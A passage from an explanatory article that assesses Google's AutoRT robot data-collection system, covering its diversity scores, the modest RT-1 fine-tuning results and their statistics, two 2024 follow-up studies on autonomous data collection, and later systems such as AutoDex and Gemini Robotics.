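| AutoRT, scenes described by PaLI | 1.100 |
| AutoRT, scenes described by FlexCap | 1.137 |
| Optimum | 1.414 |

AutoRT scored slightly higher than all three earlier datasets, whose tasks people had designed. The team compared two VLMs, and AutoRT closed about 8% of the gap between RT-1's score and the optimum with PaLI and 19% with FlexCap.

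Some of the difference between the VLMs may come from wording alone. FlexCap mentioned colours more often, which led to tasks such as picking up "the blue and yellow object", where PaLI's description might lead to picking up a toy. Naming the colours changes the embedding, but the arm makes much the same movement. The team also compared the VLMs on 70 stored scenes without running the robots, so this comparison covers only proposed tasks.

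For the images, they used a version of CLIP, a model that gives pictures and text comparable embeddings. It produced an embedding for each episode from the first and last images, and an algorithm sorted these embeddings into 1,000 clusters. A new episode's score is its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster, so a can on a chair in an unfamiliar lounge should score higher than a can on a familiar counter.

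The team compared the visual diversity of successful episodes from each collect policy with that of RT-1's data. All three policies scored higher than RT-1, and teleoperation scored highest. RT-1's data came entirely from teleoperation, so human control can't explain AutoRT's greater diversity. Ahn and colleagues attribute it to the wider range of surroundings.

Neither score measures how varied the movements were. The image score leaves out everything between the first and last images, and two very different instructions can lead to the same scripted pick. This gap matters because Ahn and colleagues expected varied motions to be what robots lacked next. They plotted the arm's paths, and the teleoperated ones were visibly more varied than the scripted ones, but they didn't measure the difference. Since 95% of the episodes were scripted picks, most of the dataset shows one simple movement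 in many places.

A high score doesn't make an episode useful, either. Supervisors could raise the image score by turning over a recycling bin, whether or not a robot would learn anything from it. Better evidence suggests that variety helps when the examples are good. *Physical AI*, an October 2026 survey by Bin Gao and colleagues, cites research in which policies performed better in new settings as the number of environments and objects in their training data grew, while extra demonstrations in the same setting helped less and less. That supports collecting data in real buildings, but the finding concerns human demonstrations, which made up only 4% of AutoRT's episodes.

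### What RT-1 learned from the data

For the training test, Ahn and colleagues co-fine-tuned RT-1 on an equal mix of its original data and AutoRT data. They chose RT-1 because it was quicker and cheaper to train than RT-2. They call the method filtered behaviour cloning, which normally means that a model imitates only successful episodes. If that is what they did, about 59,000 of AutoRT's episodes were not used in training.

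They tested the model on two kinds of task that RT-1 did badly:

- **Picking at new heights.** The robot tried four picking tasks at each of three heights: a desk, a shorter table and the floor. It attempted each task twice, for a total of 24 attempts.
- **Wiping.** The robot had a table, a sponge and a cloth. It attempted five wiping instructions twice each, for a total of 10 attempts.

| Model | Picking at new heights | Wiping |
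|---|---|---|
| Original RT-1 | 0 of 24 (0%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| RT-1 with all AutoRT data | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| RT-1 with teleoperated AutoRT data only | 0 of 24 (0%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |

These counts are too small to establish that the data helped. If the extra training had no effect, the probability of a difference at least this unlikely would be about 0.23 for picking and 0.58 for wiping, by a two-sided Fisher's exact test. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Combining the two kinds of task, with 1 success in 34 attempts before the extra training and 6 in 34 after, still gives about 0.11. The data may well have helped, but finding out would require a much larger test.

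Ahn and colleagues also conclude from the last row that the autonomous episodes can be useful, because the model could not pick at new heights without them. This is plausible, since the scripted policy had tried to pick things up from many surfaces. But the conclusion rests on the same three successful picks. They also didn't compare AutoRT's data with an equal amount collected another way, so even a clear improvement would not have shown that it was worth having an LLM choose the tasks.

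Ahn and colleagues call the training a "sanity check" and describe the gains as modest. They point out that they were trying to collect diverse data, not to achieve high success rates, and that such sparse data are hard to learn from. AutoRT averaged about 12 attempts per instruction, of which fewer than three succeeded, while RT-1's original dataset had about 186 demonstrations per task. The real gap is smaller, because several of AutoRT's instructions can describe the same skill, but a model still had few good examples of anything other than picking.

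The researchers expected better results if data collection and the policy developed together, so that the robots could practise skills they could almost perform. In AutoRT, the two were separate. The paper's conclusion is less cautious than the rest of it, saying the training demonstrated "novel capabilities and improved generalization over state of the art models". That is too strong for six successes in 34 attempts, and RT-1 was no longer Google's most advanced robot model.

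### Two tests of autonomous collection

Press coverage tended to focus on the constitution's connection to Asimov, but researchers who took up the paper were more interested in whether robots could collect useful training data by themselves. Two university teams published experiments on this in 2024 and reached very different conclusions. Each team included an AutoRT contributor, with Sergey Levine on the more optimistic study and Dorsa Sadigh on the more sceptical one.

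The optimistic study came from the University of California, Berkeley. In *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2024) describe AutoRT as the setup most similar to theirs, but note that it only proposed tasks for data collection. It had no automatic way to detect success and no method for improving the policy. Their system, SOAR, had both.

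SOAR ran on five robot arms at fixed tables. A VLM chose from a list of tasks that the arms could physically do, because it couldn't reliably judge this itself and might, for example, suggest opening a microwave that was out of reach. Of the tasks the VLM considered possible, the robot attempted the one it had tried least often. An image-editing model then generated a picture of what the scene should look like after the next part of the task, and the policy tried to reach that state. At the end, the VLM judged from the last image whether the robot had succeeded.

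SOAR also learned differently from its attempts, by training the policy to reach images taken from later in the same recording, which showed states the robot had reached. A recording of a robot failing to put a carrot in a bowl is still a good example of moving the carrot to where it ended up. This made mistakes by the VLM less harmful. The team still used the VLM's judgments to select successful attempts, so that training concentrated on useful tasks.

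After about 120 robot-hours of collection in ten scenes, the average success rate rose from 28% to 57% for policies trained on data from the scene where they were tested. In a smaller comparison on six tasks, the success rate was 33% before the new data, 58% for policies trained on data from one scene, and 65% for a policy trained on data from all ten. A policy trained directly on the written instructions reached 32% with data from one scene and 28% with data from all ten. So how much the autonomous data helped could depend heavily on how a policy learned from it.

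The sceptical study, from Stanford, examined the human work involved and the alternatives to it. In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) tested methods that train a policy on demonstrations, let it practise, and then retrain it on its own successes. They cite AutoRT as one of several projects pursuing this general idea.

They had wanted to study laundry, but kept having to choose easier tasks:

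- **Folding a sock.** A policy trained on 250 demonstrations succeeded only about 30% of the time. A model trained to recognise a correctly folded sock was still wrong in 10% to 20% of cases.
- **Hanging an oven mitt.** Success was easier to detect, but the policy's success rate fell over several hundred attempts. The researchers suspected that constant handling was deforming the mitt, because performance recovered after it had rested for several hours. About once in 100 attempts, the mitt also got stuck or fell out of reach, so they tied a string to it.
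- **Rigid objects.** They finally settled on hanging a roll of tape on a hook and putting a plastic nut on a peg, along with five simulated tasks.

This preparation was human work too, even though nobody was operating the arm. AutoRT's staff had similar work preparing the buildings.

On the easier tasks, Mirchandani and colleagues ran more than 10,000 real-world evaluations and collected over 100 hours of autonomous data. Adding the robot's successes to the training data usually improved performance by about 10 to 20 percentage points, but the gains often levelled off, and on some tasks the extra data made the policy slightly worse. Additional human demonstrations generally helped more than even ten times as much autonomous data. On the tape task, for example, the researchers compared policies trained on 20 or 50 demonstrations plus up to 320 autonomous successes.

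They also tested an idea close to AutoRT's diversity score by giving unusual episodes more weight during training in one simulated task. This helped somewhat with a small or moderate number of demonstrations and hurt slightly with more. Adding a few demonstrations helped more than the reweighting did. The robot's attempts were more useful for finding starting positions from which it failed, so that a person could demonstrate the task from there. These demonstrations improved the policy more than the same number from random positions.

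The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Zhou and colleagues mainly asked whether autonomous data improved a policy, and whether their way of using the data was better than others. Mirchandani and colleagues also asked whether people could have achieved more by spending the same effort on demonstrations. Autonomous data can double a policy's success rate even when the same effort spent on demonstrations would have raised it more.

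Zhou and colleagues also began with a policy trained on a large dataset covering many tasks, whereas Mirchandani and colleagues at Stanford trained a new policy for each task and acknowledge that large-scale pretraining or learning many tasks together could change their results. Neither study tested AutoRT's own data, most of which came from a scripted program rather than a robot practising what it had learned. But the studies do suggest that the RT-1 test should have measured how much RT-1 would have improved if AutoRT's staff had simply recorded more demonstrations.

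### What later systems changed

By late 2026, reviewers treated AutoRT as an early example of using AI models to organise data collection. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph, also called *Physical AI*, says AutoRT's contribution was to combine scene descriptions, task choice, safety rules and the available policies in one process. It also argues, based on Mirchandani and colleagues' findings, that autonomous collection moves some human work from operating robots to preparing their surroundings and checking results.

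Gao and colleagues illustrate the problem in their survey by contrasting AutoRT with QT-Opt, whose seven arms made more than 580,000 grasp attempts in about 800 robot-hours. The system checked whether each grasp had succeeded by comparing pictures of a bin before and after it, and the robot reset the scene by dropping the object back in. A scripted policy collected the data until the learned policy succeeded half the time and took over. A further 28,000 attempts with the learned policy raised its success rate on unfamiliar objects from 87% to 96%.

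Those methods don't work for most of what AutoRT attempted. A picture of a bin can't show whether someone has wiped a table properly, and dropping a cup won't restore an arrangement of cups. The survey concludes that autonomous collection scales only when labelling and resets are reliable, and that AutoRT depended on people for safety and supervision. It misstates one result by saying that the 31 proposals AutoRT should have rejected were unsafe. Ahn and colleagues called them unsuitable, which includes tasks that were merely impossible.

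More recent systems still do well when success is easy to check. In *AutoDex* (2026), a robot hand practised grasping objects, and a grasp counted if it lifted the object 5 cm and held it for three seconds. The system succeeded in 50.7% of its attempts, against 71.7% for teleoperation. But in a comparison covering 500 recordings, it needed only an estimated 12 minutes of human attention to place objects and recover from problems. For a task like this, saving so much operator time may justify a lower success rate.

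Another way to get reliable labels is to choose a job whose answers are already known. Grannen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Robot-Powered Data Flywheels*, sent a robot along the shelves of an East Asian library for two weeks. A VLM read the titles and call numbers in its photographs, and software checked them against the library's catalogue. The researchers then trained the VLM further on the images that passed the check. Sadigh was also an author of this paper, but it doesn't cite AutoRT.

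The robot scanned 2,103 shelves, and the VLM's accuracy at identifying books rose from 32% to 71.8%. The VLM also became better at reading difficult English and Chinese text elsewhere. Most of the improvement came from the first hour and a half of data. People had to intervene 26 times, for less than five minutes on average, while the robot saved librarians an estimated 18.7 hours of scanning. Unlike AutoRT's robots, it did useful work while collecting data. But the training improved only the VLM and not the policy that moved the robot, so we learn little from the result about how to teach robots new movements.

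Failed episodes may also be more useful now than they were in 2024. The Shanghai monograph describes PlayWorld, a 2026 project in which robots handled objects freely to produce data for a world model, which predicts what will happen after an action. A missed grasp is a poor example for a robot to imitate, but a world model can learn from it how an object slips or rolls away. AutoRT's failures might be useful in the same way, but finding out would take a new training experiment. The monograph recommends judging data collection by how much a robot's abilities improve per hour of human or robot time. AutoRT's total of 77,000 episodes is little evidence of such improvement on its own.

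Google DeepMind's newer models also address the shortage of data by making recordings useful to more kinds of robot. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could transfer movements learned on one robot to another without specialised training for each body. Google DeepMind (2026) said in July that Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, which runs on the robot itself, could adapt to a completely new body with a few hours of data. Training still requires a large and varied data set, but a laboratory need not collect one from scratch for every new machine.

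AutoRT gave each robot a separate task, so the robots didn't need to cooperate. Gemini Robotics ER 2, one of the July models, is a VLM that plans tasks, communicates with people and lets robots work on a task together. Google demonstrated this with Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 and a Franka F3 Duo, and described different machines handing work to one another through a shared understanding of the task. The cooperation is meant for jobs that no single robot is suited to, whereas AutoRT was meant to record as many different attempts as its supervisors could manage.

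Parada describes Gemini Robotics 2.5 as a vision-language-action model, which, like RT-2, turns images and instructions into movements. According to InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026), the aims included faster learning and better dexterity and reliability. A better policy of this kind could help a fleet like AutoRT's by needing fewer examples of each new task and by collecting more successful ones without an operator, which RT-2 rarely managed.
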